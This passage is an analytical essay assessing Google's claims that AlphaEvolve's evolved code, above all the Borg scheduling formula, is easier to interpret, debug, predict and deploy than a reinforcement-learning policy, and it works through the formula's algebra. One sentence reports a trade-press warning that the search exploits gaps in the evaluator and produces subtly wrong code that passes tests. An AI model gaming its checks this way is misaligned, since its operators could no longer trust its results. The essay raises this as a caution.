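# Readable code as a reason to deploy AlphaEvolve's infrastructure heuristics

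## AlphaEvolve, heuristics and neural policies: the background

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It uses large language models to propose changes to a program and automated tests to select which changes to keep. One of the programs it produced now helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centers. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper on the system, reports that Google chose this program over deep reinforcement learning because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

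Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error, adjusting its numerical weights to make decisions that earned a high reward more likely. Both approaches are machine learning, but AlphaEvolve gives the operator a rule written as code, while deep reinforcement learning produces a network that makes the decisions itself, which engineers call a neural policy.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

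To start AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a working program and an evaluator that scores it. Comments in the program mark the beginning and end of each block that AlphaEvolve may change, and the rest stays fixed. The starting blocks can be crude; Novikov and colleagues allow functions that only return a constant. The evaluator is usually a Python function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. A plain-language request is not enough, and Google Cloud's customer guide, *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, calls for working code and a set of metrics on which it could improve.

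From there the system repeats five steps:

1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from those programs, their scores and any background the user has added, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model answers with edits. Each edit quotes a passage of the parent program exactly and gives the text that should replace it.
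4. The system applies the edits and the evaluator runs the resulting child program. Users can put the easy tests first, so that faulty candidates drop out before the costly ones.
5. The child enters the database with its scores and may become a parent in its turn.

The database keeps the top-scoring program along with good programs that work differently, because a search that drew only on the top scorer would stay close to a single idea. At launch, two of Google's Gemini models proposed the edits, a fast one for volume and a stronger one for occasional better suggestions. Thousands of proposals are enough, and testing one can take on the order of 100 compute-hours. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, which needed about a million samples and evolved one short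 function at a time. AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files, hundreds of lines long, in any programming language.

AlphaEvolve's search produces a program that runs without a language model. The search itself is harder to interpret, because nobody can work out from Gemini's weights why it proposed a particular edit. The model may write a rationale next to its edit (in one example in the white paper, the rationale is that an image classifier needs more capacity), but the evaluator runs only the code, so a mistaken rationale does not itself lower the program's score. Without a step that favors simplicity, a high-scoring program that is hard to read survives as easily as a clear one. FunSearch drew shorter programs from its database more often, and AlphaEvolve's users can have a language model grade simplicity and add the grade to the scores.

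Much therefore depends on the people who review the result. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a commercial version, which became generally available in July 2026. The trade publication InfoQ warned in *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) that the search will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure, for example by producing fast code that is subtly wrong in ways the tests miss. JetBrains, a maker of programming tools and an early customer, told Google that JetBrains engineers are still responsible for the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

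### Borg and the packing problem

AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule works inside Borg, the system that starts, restarts and monitors the applications Google runs. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes groups of machines, called cells, with a median size of about 10,000 machines. To place a job, Borg first finds the machines that meet the job's constraints and have enough resources for it, then scores and ranks them. AlphaEvolve's rule affects the ranking but not which machines are eligible.

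The underlying problem is called bin packing, which means fitting items of various sizes into as few containers of fixed capacity as possible. Finding the best packing is intractable in general, so practitioners use heuristics, quick rules that do well without guaranteeing the optimum. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores, and machines A, B and C have 6, 5 and 9 free. First fit chooses A, the first machine on the list with enough room. Best fit chooses B, which would have the fewest cores left over. Worst fit chooses C, which has the most free cores.

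*Scheduling Jobs with Random Resource Requirements in Computing Clusters* (2019) points out that the classical bin-packing problem has items that never leave and an endless supply of bins, whereas a real cluster has jobs that come and go and a fixed number of servers. Jobs also need several resources at once, and a machine can run out of one while it still has plenty of another. A server with no free memory can't accept more jobs, even if a third of its processor is idle. Engineers call the idle part a stranded resource.

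Google used several of these rules in turn. According to Verma and colleagues, Borg's first scoring method spread work across all machines, much like worst fit. This left headroom for load spikes but broke the free space into pieces too small for large jobs. Best fit kept some machines empty for large jobs but hurt any job whose owner had underestimated its needs. By 2015 Borg used a hybrid that aimed to reduce stranded resources and packed about 3–5% more efficiently than best fit. These scoring methods were built by hand, and AlphaEvolve's search later began from the heuristic then in production. Small gains matter at this scale. *Evaluation of Dynamic Vector Bin Packing for Virtual Machine Placement* (Lee and Tang, 2026) cites an estimate that a 1% cut in fragmentation could save a large cloud provider around $100 million a year.

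### One job, two ways to decide

Suppose a job needs 10% of a machine's processor and 20% of its memory. Machine A has 40% of its processor and 20% of its memory free. Machine B has 30% and 40% free.

| | Processor left over | Memory left over | Sum | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job goes to A | 30% | 0% | 30 | 30 |
| Job goes to B | 20% | 20% | 40 | 20 |

Best fit now has more than one possible definition. Choosing the smallest sum of leftovers selects A, but 30% of A's processor then can't be used until another job ends. Choosing the smallest value of the larger leftover selects B, which can still take another job. Lee and Tang tested both definitions, and one in between, on virtual-machine requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The definition based on the larger leftover generally packed best.

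Suppose the operator installs that version. The whole rule is to pick, among the machines with room, the one whose larger leftover is smallest. An engineer can redo the subtraction to see why B got the job and work out what would have changed the outcome. If B had had 45% of its processor free, it would have had 35% left over, and the job would have gone to A.

A neural policy could take the same six numbers (the job's two needs and the free resources on each machine), multiply them by learned weights layer by layer, and output a score of, say, 0.61 for A and 0.64 for B, so B is chosen again. An engineer can inspect all of the arithmetic, but no weight stands for "memory would run out" or anything else the engineer would recognize. The engineer has to change the inputs and run the network again to learn what would have changed the choice. Changing the network's behavior usually means retraining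 it and then checking that nothing else has shifted. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads AI for science at Google DeepMind, said in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on AI's Scientific Revolution*, that when a network assigns the workloads and something breaks, "you don't know how you debug this thing".

Borg checks which machines can run a job before scoring them, so neither a bad formula nor a bad neural network could place the job on a machine that cannot run it. Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction". That assurance comes from the feasibility check and does not depend on whether anyone can read the scoring rule.

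### What would count as evidence for the four qualities

Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), lists interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment as advantages of human-readable code. These are four separate claims, and each would need its own kind of support. Neither the announcement nor the white paper defines the four terms, and Kohli concedes that simplicity and interpretability have no crisp definition and depend on the human observer.

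Interpretability is the vaguest of them. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, broke it into parts, two of which matter most for code. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and the whole model and step through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The leftover rule meets both definitions. A scheduler of several hundred clean lines might well be only decomposable, since an engineer could explain any function in it and still fail to foresee what the whole would do. Lipton was writing about models that learn to predict from labelled examples and set reinforcement learning aside, but the distinction applies here too.

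Code is not necessarily easy to understand. Lipton held that no type of model is interpretable by nature, and that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers still work with that in mind. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes a comparison of supposedly interpretable models in which the experimenters capped the depth of their decision trees to keep them simulatable.

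Code is *readable* if it is in a language engineers use, so that they can follow each step. They *understand* it if they can predict what it will do in new cases and explain why it performs well. Printing the code shows that it is readable, but showing that people understand it requires testing them. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports such tests, in which people were shown formulas and asked to pick the correct output, or to answer questions about how a formula behaves as one variable moves across a range. The share of correct answers measured simulatability in the first task and decomposability in the second.

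A system is debuggable if its operators can trace a fault to a cause and repair it without rebuilding the whole system. Incident records would be good evidence if they showed how long diagnosis took and whether a local edit fixed the problem. A better test would have engineers look for planted faults in a written rule and in a neural network that does the same job. Either comparison would have to hold the tools constant, because diagnosis depends heavily on them. Borg's engineers, for example, have a simulator called Fauxmaster, which contains a complete copy of the production code for Borg's central controller and lets them step through past events from saved records. Such a replay could show which placement went wrong whether a formula or a network had scored the machines. The formula has an advantage only after that, when someone has to find the term responsible and change it.

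A system is predictable to the extent that people can know or bound its behavior on unfamiliar inputs in advance. A good result on held-out data is only partial evidence of this, because held-out data usually resembles the data used in the search. A mathematical bound is stronger evidence, but a readable rule may not have one. The classic rules first fit and best fit, for example, are both easy to read and simulate. In Lee and Tang's version of the problem, the aim is to minimize the total time that machines are in use. First fit never uses more than $(\mu+2)d+1$ times the optimal machine time, where $d$ is the number of resources and $\mu$ is the ratio of the longest job lifetime to the shortest. With two resources and a tenfold spread of lifetimes, this gives a loose bound of 25 times the optimum. Best fit has no such bound, even with a single resource, and only mathematical analysis reveals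 this difference.

The argument that code is easier to deploy predates AlphaEvolve. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already called decision procedures in ordinary code "crucially easier to deploy" than neural networks, which typically need specialized hardware and are notoriously hard to verify against a specification. An operator could document this with engineering figures, such as the hardware each option needs, the delay it adds to every decision and the hours it takes to install or withdraw. Nobody needs to understand the rule to collect these figures. The advantage is a matter of degree, since a small network can run on an ordinary processor.

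### Why an operator might insist on an interpretable model

Lipton argued that people ask for interpretability when the formal objective and the real costs diverge, because they care about something the score leaves out. This also fairly describes AlphaEvolve users, whose search optimizes only the evaluator's score. If trust were simply confidence that a model will perform well, Lipton observed, a sufficiently accurate model would have earned it and interpretability would serve no purpose. An operator who wanted only that confidence could reasonably rely on good measurements from live machines.

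The best-known argument against using black-box models comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; published in a journal in 2019) concerns decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. A common remedy for an opaque model is a second, simpler model that explains it. Rudin objected that the explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the people in charge now have two models to troubleshoot. Rudin recommended using an interpretable model in the first place.

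Rudin argued that following this advice need not reduce accuracy, at least for structured data with meaningful features, and called the supposed trade-off a myth. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. By Rudin's account, a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts as accurately. When Rudin worked on forecasting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results exposed errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting them brought much larger gains.

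Free processor and free memory are highly structured, meaningful features, which favors applying Rudin's view to data centers. But most of Rudin's cases are one-off predictions about a person or a cable, whereas each placement a scheduler makes changes the resources available to the next job. Evidence that simple models match complex ones in those cases therefore doesn't establish that they do in scheduling. Rudin also wanted models with constraints on their form, such as a small number of terms, while AlphaEvolve's only default constraint on form is the programming language.

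People at Google differ on whether choosing readable code meant giving up performance. Novikov and colleagues report that the code performed better than the reinforcement-learning approach. Kohli, explaining the motivation for the research, said a typical reinforcement-learning agent might get better results on this kind of problem but would be less interpretable. If the code did perform better, Google gave up no performance by choosing it, so the choice doesn't show how much performance Google would give up for readability.

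## What Google reported about each deployment

The white paper covers four parts of Google's computing stack: the scheduling rule in Borg, a rule for dividing up matrix multiplications when training Gemini, an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and the compiled code for a common step in language models. It mentions reinforcement learning as a rejected alternative only in the scheduling case. The alternatives were different in the other three cases, and Google made no claim about readability for two of those three.

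### The scheduling rule

The rule takes the processor and memory that a job needs and the processor and memory free on one machine, and returns a priority score. Borg sends the job to the machine with the highest score. Novikov and colleagues add that Borg also weighs "other objectives", so an engineer who had only the formula could not always tell which machine would get a job.

Google evaluated candidate rules in a simulator of its data centers, using historical snapshots of workloads and capacity from across the fleet. The team then tested the winning rule on recent workloads not used in the search. It beat the rule then in production, so Google installed it across the fleet, where measurements agreed with the simulator. On average, the new rule recovers stranded capacity equal to 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Novikov and colleagues wrote in the May 2025 launch announcement that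 the rule had been in production for over a year.

This is good evidence that the new rule beats the old one, because the last test took place on live machines, where a flaw in the simulator could no longer inflate the result. However, Google gives an average without a range, and it does not explain whether it compared cells running the old rule with cells running the new one, or compared the whole fleet before and after the change. A before-and-after comparison would be weaker evidence, because the mix of jobs also changes over time.

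The published function is seven lines long, and Novikov and colleagues call it "remarkably simple". The search used an early version of the system, and they do not mention whether they asked for simplicity, for example by adding a simplicity grade to the score. The function may be short because of a deliberate constraint or by luck. The difference matters to anyone hoping to repeat the result, since another search on the same problem might return two hundred lines.

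Novikov and colleagues make the case for readability in one sentence. They say the code performs better than deep reinforcement learning and has "clear advantages" in the four operational qualities, which they call "essential" for a mission-critical system. They do not say who chose the code over deep reinforcement learning. They built AlphaEvolve themselves, and they quote no engineer who runs Borg.

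### The missing rival

Google appears to have published nothing else about the reinforcement-learning approach, including its score, a description of the network or its inputs, or how much effort went into training it. The wording could refer to a network that Google trained and tested in the same simulator on the same unseen workloads, a half-finished prototype, or a judgment by experienced engineers that a network was unlikely to do better. A full test would make the claim about the network nearly as solid as the claim about the old rule, whereas a judgment by engineers would only be an informed opinion.

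A neural policy might outperform a short formula by using information the formula ignores, such as the queue of waiting jobs or the time of day. If Google's network received only the same four numbers as the formula, it had little chance to show that advantage.

Kohli said that a reinforcement-learning agent might get better results, but was talking about a typical agent and did not mention the one Google turned down, so the comment does not establish how that agent performed. In its written summary of the interview, Sequoia Capital went further and reported that engineers prefer interpretable code "even with slightly lower performance". Kohli came close to saying this in the interview, but never said how much performance engineers would give up.

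There is even less evidence for the four operational qualities. A year in production is long enough to build up a record of faults, repairs and edits, but Google has not released one. Novikov and colleagues describe no case of an engineer tracing a bad placement to the formula or changing the formula by hand after the rollout. They also do not report how long the formula or the network took to debug or install, or how much delay each added to a decision. The test on unseen workloads is relevant to predictability, but those workloads came from the same fleet, and the team reports no trial on deliberately strange inputs.

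On the facts as reported, a company that cared nothing for readability would have installed the same formula, so the deployment doesn't show how much Google valued readability. Only a case in which the more readable option performed worse could show that. If the network had recovered 0.9% of the fleet's capacity and Google had still installed the 0.7% formula, then Google would have valued the formula's operational qualities at 0.2% of the fleet's capacity or more.

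### Tiling for Gemini's training

A kernel is a small program that carries out one heavy computation on an accelerator chip. The kernel here multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. Large matrices do not fit in the chip's fast memory, so the kernel cuts them into blocks, called tiles, and works through these in turn. To multiply an $M \times N$ tile by an $N \times P$ tile, someone has to choose $M$, $N$ and $P$. Tiles that are too large overflow the memory, while the chip spends its time moving data if they are too small. The best choice depends on the shapes of the full matrices, the dimensions that suit the chip's multiplication unit, the memory that neighboring operations need, and compiler details.

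Kernel engineers could use autotuning, an automatic search that tries many tile sizes and keeps the fastest. But every change in the shape of the matrices requires a new search, which interrupts researchers' work. Engineers could instead write a heuristic that picks a tile size for any shape, but this takes deep knowledge of the kernel and the hardware. AlphaEvolve's task was to improve the heuristic that Google's experts had written.

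The evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs (Tensor Processing Units, Google's own AI chips), so the measurements didn't depend on a simulator. Google automatically collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, used half of them in the search, and kept the other half to test whether the heuristic worked more generally. Novikov and colleagues report an average speedup of 23% over the experts' heuristic and a 1% cut in Gemini's overall training time. The two figures are consistent if the kernel had been taking up roughly 4–5% of the training time. Google put the heuristic into production, so Gemini models helped to speed up Gemini's own training.

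The team does not give a separate figure for the held-out shapes, which would have been the clearest measure of how well the heuristic generalizes. It also does not compare the heuristic with autotuned tile sizes. Autotuning measures each shape individually, so the comparison would show how much speed is lost by using a general rule.

As in Borg, the surrounding system limits the damage a bad rule can do. The heuristic decides only how to divide up the multiplication, so a poor choice of tile slows the kernel but does not corrupt the result. This is true whether code or a neural network makes the choice.

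Google's stated reasons for using a heuristic for tiling are high performance on any input shape, less engineering time, and convenience for the people who develop Gemini. None of these depends on anyone reading the heuristic. A small neural network that picked good tile sizes for unfamiliar shapes could offer the same advantages. Novikov and colleagues do not discuss that option, so the tiling case shows that Google was willing to deploy evolved code, but not whether Google chose the heuristic because it was code.

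### A circuit in the TPU

Hardware engineers describe a digital circuit in Verilog, a language that specifies what the circuit should do with each bit. They then rewrite the Verilog by hand to save power and space on the chip. This can take highly skilled people months. Software called a synthesis tool then turns the Verilog into logic gates.

AlphaEvolve received the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit inside the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, which engineers had already optimized heavily. The aim was to reduce area and power without changing the circuit's function. AlphaEvolve found what Novikov and colleagues call a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. For example, the sum of two 8-bit numbers is at most 510, which fits in 9 bits, so a circuit that sets aside 12 bits for the sum has three that are always zero.

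The TPU's designers confirmed that the rewritten circuit was correct, and Google integrated it into an upcoming chip. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that downstream synthesis tools had independently made the same improvement, so the finished chip would probably have had the saving anyway. AlphaEvolve made the change earlier, in the source code. The paper gives no figure for the area or power saved.

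Google says a key advantage in this deployment is that AlphaEvolve communicates its changes in the language that hardware engineers already use, "fostering trust and simplifying adoption". This is plausible, because a designer can compare the old and new lines to see which bits were removed, and the change fits into the existing workflow without translation. But Google did not report any measurement of trust, such as the share of AlphaEvolve's proposals that designers accepted or the time they spent on review.

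The claim also lacks a stated comparison. In scheduling, the alternative to readable code was a network that would make the decisions itself. In circuit design, the product is a circuit whoever proposes it, and an engineer would expect the proposal to be in Verilog or a similar language. The rewrite also had to pass what Novikov and colleagues call "robust verification methods", so a designer could reasonably have trusted it for that reason and found the language merely convenient.

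### Attention code written by a compiler

The remaining case is hard to fit into a general argument from readability, because AlphaEvolve worked on code that people do not normally edit. Attention is the core computation of transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, and FlashAttention is a widely used way to compute it efficiently. Google's engineers write FlashAttention as a kernel. A compiler called XLA then translates the kernel and the code around it into a series of intermediate representations, each closer to what the hardware runs.

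AlphaEvolve edited the intermediate representations directly. Novikov and colleagues note that these representations exist to help with debugging and that developers are not meant to change them. The compiler had already optimized the code, which belonged to a transformer that Google runs at scale on graphics processors. The goal was to shorten the transformer's running time. AlphaEvolve made the attention kernel 32% faster and sped up the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and processes its outputs by 15%.

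AlphaEvolve was free to alter the computation itself, so a bad edit here could produce wrong numbers, which a bad tile size could not. At every step, the evaluator compared the edited code with the original on random inputs. Random tests can miss a fault that shows up only on rare inputs, but according to Novikov and colleagues, human experts rigorously confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

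Reading the code probably mattered more here than in the other three cases. To vouch for the program on every possible input, the experts had to establish exactly what it did. They did this from compiler output, which was not designed to be easy to read, but its explicit instructions gave them something definite to reason about. Google has not described how they did it, including whether they reasoned by hand or used proof software and how many hours they needed. Other companies could learn a lot from those details about how much effort this kind of assurance takes.

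Novikov and colleagues do not claim that the edited code was easy to interpret or debug, and they do not report deploying it. They say such optimizations could be built into existing compilers, so this case is a demonstration and weaker evidence of what Google will deploy.

### The same results in later announcements

Google described these results again in its launch announcement and in December 2025, when Google Cloud offered AlphaEvolve to selected customers. The main percentages hardly changed, but some of the details did.

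| Case | Novikov and colleagues, white paper | Novikov and colleagues, launch announcement | Vuskovic and Nawalgaria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Code preferred to deep reinforcement learning for performance and four operational qualities | Same four qualities, credited to human-readable code; no mention of reinforcement learning | A better way to schedule tasks; no reason for the choice |
| Tiling | Engineering time cut from several months to days | Engineering time cut from weeks to days | No figure for engineering time |
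| Circuit | Unnecessary bits removed; synthesis tools also caught them | Unnecessary bits removed; no mention of synthesis tools | "More efficient arithmetic circuits" that accelerated TPU design |
| Attention | 32% faster kernel | Up to 32.5% faster kernel | Not included |

The difference in engineering time is the hardest to explain. Several months of dedicated work and "weeks of expert effort" are hard to reconcile as descriptions of the same project, and neither version reports the hours worked or the number of engineers. The saving may well be large, but the figure is best treated as an impression. The gap between 32% and 32.5% looks like rounding, though "up to" makes a single reported result sound like the top of a range.

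The omission about the circuit matters more, because readers of the two announcements would not learn that standard tools had found the same saving, and would probably overestimate what AlphaEvolve contributed to the chip. The launch announcement also replaces the argument about trust with one about teamwork, describing Verilog as the basis for "a collaborative approach between AI and hardware engineers".

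### Google's reports from 2026

In May 2026, a year after AlphaEvolve's launch, Novikov and colleagues reported that it had gone from pilot testing to being a core component of Google's infrastructure. Google now uses it regularly to optimize the design of its next-generation TPUs. The report also includes several new software results.

One deployment concerns cache replacement, the choice of what to remove from a small, fast memory when it is full and new data arrives. AlphaEvolve helped find more efficient policies in two days, while earlier efforts had taken people months. Another concerns Spanner, Google's distributed database, which stores data in a log-structured merge-tree and periodically combines the stored files. This process, called compaction, rewrites data already in storage, so Spanner writes more data than its users submit. The ratio of data written to data submitted is called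 write amplification. AlphaEvolve refined the heuristics that govern compaction and reduced write amplification by 20%.

In a third result, AlphaEvolve "provided insights" for new compiler strategies that cut the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%. The phrase suggests that engineers learned something from the evolved code and used it in their own designs. That would be an advantage of code over a neural policy, since ideas extracted from a program can be useful elsewhere. But the report does not explain what the insights were or who drew them.

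These results show that Google has kept using AlphaEvolve, which is some evidence that it has not caused much trouble in production, since companies tend to drop tools that do. The results add little about why Google prefers code. For the cache and Spanner work, Novikov and colleagues publish neither the code nor the test set, and they do not compare the new heuristics with neural policies. The report also omits the four qualities from 2025, and it uses the word "interpretable" only once, in a passing mention of models from neuroscience.

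Some other results in the report involve neural networks. In one electricity grid problem, AlphaEvolve helped raise the share of cases in which a trained network found a feasible solution from 14% to over 88%. An engineer could read AlphaEvolve's changes to such a project and still be unable to read the network that produces the answers. Using AlphaEvolve therefore does not guarantee a readable decision rule. Google got one in scheduling because it used AlphaEvolve to search for the scoring function itself.

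The report also includes a remark by Jeff Dean, then chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it directly into the silicon of its next-generation TPUs.

It is unclear whether Dean meant the circuit from the white paper. If so, "counterintuitive" is a surprising word for a simple removal of unnecessary bits that ordinary synthesis tools also found. If Dean meant a newer design, the remark would complicate the idea that Google deploys designs because engineers can read them. Engineers could presumably read the new circuit, as they could the old one, but Google used it even though it went against their intuitions about how such a circuit should look. The obvious explanation is that designers can verify what a circuit computes even when its structure seems unnatural to them, although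 Dean did not say how Google checked this one.

AlphaEvolve went on general sale in July 2026. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) repeat the TPU, Spanner and storage results, now describing the circuit as a "counterintuitive circuit layout". They offer no new evidence on how Google checked the circuit. In *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, Beyer (2026) again uses readability as a selling point, telling prospective customers that the tool returns human-readable code. InfoQ pointed out that every performance figure in the release comes from Google or its customers, and that there are no independent benchmarks.

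The custom,er comments that Google selected are mixed on the value of understanding the result. The quantum computing company qBraid had spent years refining a family of encodings, and it praised AlphaEvolve for returning "something we could read, verify, and understand". The payments company Klarna was pleased instead with deep rewrites that "no engineer would have tried". Over three weeks, AlphaEvolve worked through almost 6,000 candidate programs for one of Klarna's largest machine-learning training pipelines and doubled its throughput. In its comment, Klarna emphasized that the work met the strict reproducibility rules of regulated finance, but did not say whether its engineers understood why the rewrites worked.

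Google's instructions leave the question of readability to the customer. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius suggest scoring programs on correctness, performance and operational constraints, but do not list readability among their examples. Their four steps end with the customer deploying the optimized algorithm "directly into your production workloads", and do not include a review by engineers of the kind JetBrains insists on.

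## What the published scheduling rule says when it is read closely

The scheduling rule is the only deployed heuristic that Google has published in full, so outsiders can check what an engineer learns from reading it. Novikov and colleagues show the code beside a plot of its scores but don't analyze it. The algebra and examples that follow are this report's own, and anyone can check them against the code.

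### A penalty for mismatch and a preference for room

The function starts by working out two shares. Let $x$ be the CPU a job requires divided by the CPU free on a machine, and let $y$ be the same fraction for memory. A job that needs 4 of a machine's 16 free CPUs has $x = 0.25$. The score is

$$S = -\left(x + y + \frac{y}{x} + \frac{x}{y}\right)$$

and the machine with the highest score, which is the one with the smallest sum in the brackets, ranks first. The last two terms mean little on their own, but they combine neatly:

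$$\frac{y}{x} + \frac{x}{y} = \frac{x^2 + y^2}{xy} = 2 + \frac{(x-y)^2}{xy}$$

The 2 is the same for every machine, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The fraction after it is zero when $x = y$ and grows as the two shares move apart. The shares are equal when the job needs CPU and memory in the same ratio as the machine has them free. For example, a job that needs 4 GB per CPU matches a machine with 10 CPUs and 40 GB free. The fraction penalizes mismatch because if every job took equal shares of both resources, they would run out together and neither would be stranded.

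Engineers had used the idea before. *Dynamic Fractional Resource Scheduling vs. Batch Scheduling* (2011) describes a heuristic that sorts jobs into a CPU-heavy list and a memory-heavy list. If a machine has a larger percentage of its memory free than of its CPU, the heuristic searches the memory-heavy list for a job. Someone who knew that literature would probably recognize the purpose of AlphaEvolve's last two terms after doing the algebra.

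The remaining part, $x + y$, is small when a job would take little of a machine's free capacity. The formula subtracts this sum, so machines with more free capacity score higher.

Mismatch can outweigh free space by any amount. If the job fits, neither share exceeds 1, so $x + y$ is at most 2, but the mismatch penalty has no upper limit. When the two ratios differ by a factor of $k$, the last two terms add up to $k + 1/k$. The mismatch penalty is the excess over 2, which is 0.5 for a factor of two, 2.25 for a factor of four and 8.1 for a factor of ten. Beyond a factor of $2 + \sqrt{3}$, or about 3.7, a machine scores worse than every perfectly matched machine, even one that the job would fill completely.

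A perfect match is not quite the optimum, though. For a fixed $y$, setting the derivative with respect to $x$ to zero gives

$$1 - \frac{y}{x^2} + \frac{1}{y} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{y}{\sqrt{1+y}}$$

This value is always below $y$, so the best machine has more free CPU than a perfect match would. The difference is slight for small jobs (at $y = 0.1$ the best $x$ is about 0.095) but large for a job that needs all of a machine's free memory, where the best $x$ is about 0.71. The formula is symmetric in CPU and memory, so the same is true with the two swapped.

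### A job and four machines

Suppose a job needs 4 CPUs and 16 GB of memory, and four machines have room for it.

| Free on the machine | $x$ | $y$ | $x + y$ | $y/x + x/y$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 CPUs, 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | −2.2 |
| 8 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| 32 CPUs, 20 GB | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.925 | 6.56 | −7.5 |

The machine's last place is unsurprising because putting the job there would leave 28 CPUs with only 4 GB of memory to share, and most of those CPUs would probably sit idle.

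The other three machines all match the job perfectly and differ only in how much room they have, and the rule ranks the emptiest first. The machine that the job would fill exactly ranks third, though best fit would have put it first. Among matched machines, AlphaEvolve's rule therefore behaves like worst fit, which Borg had moved away from by 2015.

Google has good reasons to want some machines completely empty. In *LAVA*, a paper on how Google places virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent), Ling, Worah and colleagues (2024) explain that the largest ones need an empty host and that empty hosts also let Google install security patches faster. Taken alone, the formula works against keeping machines empty, since an empty machine of the right shape scores near the top. Borg's other objectives may keep machines empty, or busy cells may have few empty machines to choose from,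 but the code doesn't show which.

Suppose a fifth machine has 5 CPUs and 16 GB free, so $x = 0.8$, $y = 1$ and the score is −3.85. That beats the exact fit, although the job would use up all the memory and strand a CPU. Any machine with 16 GB and more than 4 but fewer than 8 CPUs free also beats the exact fit. The rule, which Google installed to recover stranded resources, can therefore rank a placement that strands three CPUs above one that strands none.

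The rule may still be good despite this, because exact fits are presumably rare and Google measured a net gain across the fleet. But although the seven lines are easy to read, understanding them takes a page of algebra. An engineer who knew the rule's purpose and had only glanced at the code would probably have predicted the opposite ranking.

### Misleading names and a missing check

The two shares are called `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual` in the code. A residual is what remains, but these variables hold the share that the job consumes. On the machine with 40 free CPUs, the "CPU residual" is 10%, although 90% of the free CPU would remain. The axes of Google's plot have the same labels.

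The mistake reverses the meaning of the first part of the formula. A reader who trusted the variable names would think the minus sign penalizes leftovers, and would conclude that the rule favors tight packing, as best fit does. Among matched machines, it does the reverse. Testing could not have caught the mistake, because renaming a variable leaves every score unchanged. Novikov and colleagues do not explain where the names came from. Gemini may have written them, or they may have been carried over from the older rule.

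Even so, Google's claim of interpretability holds up fairly well for this function. It is simulatable in Lipton's sense, because a person can compute any score with eight arithmetic operations. It is less clearly decomposable, because $y/x$ has no intuitive meaning until someone combines it with $x/y$. Anyone who reads the division in the code can also see that the name is wrong.

Reading the rule also reveals a possible fault. If a job requests no CPU, $x$ is zero and $y/x$ divides by zero. The published function is in Python, where this would normally stop the program with an error. Verma and colleagues reported in 2015 that all of Borg's components were written in C++, where the same division usually returns infinity. Every machine would then score minus infinity, so the rule could not rank them. Borg may forbid such requests, or other code may catch them first, but Google has published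 neither the surrounding code nor the production version of the function.

Requests close to zero do occur. Verma and colleagues found that 20% of non-production tasks asked for less than 0.1 of a CPU core. Suppose a job requests 0.05 of a CPU and 4 GB. A machine with 20 CPUs and 80 GB free scores −20.1, and a machine with 1 CPU and 80 GB free scores −2.1, so the job goes to the second machine, where CPU is scarce. This is sensible for packing, because the job uses memory that might otherwise be stranded. However, Verma and colleagues also noted that some batch jobs request little CPU so that they can start easily, then run on whatever CPU is idle. Such a job could borrow nearly 20 CPUs on the first machine but less than one on the second.

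An engineer who received complaints about slow batch jobs could use a calculator to trace the problem from a bad placement to the term $y/x$. A plausible repair would be to add one line that treats every CPU request as at least 0.1 before dividing, which would not change the scores of jobs that request more. Debuggability is therefore the most persuasive of the four claims for the formula itself, though the engineer would still need the simulator to find out whether the repair wasted any capacity.

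The word "free" could also be read in two ways. When Borg checks whether a job fits, it counts resources used by lower-priority tasks as available, because it can evict those tasks. If the formula does the same, a machine full of low-priority work appears to have as much room as an empty one. If it does not, a machine can pass the check with $x$ above 1. The plot's axes stop at 100%, which is consistent with the first reading but doesn't prove it. An outsider can't tell from the function which definition applies, though an engineer at Google could look it up.

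### What the code leaves out

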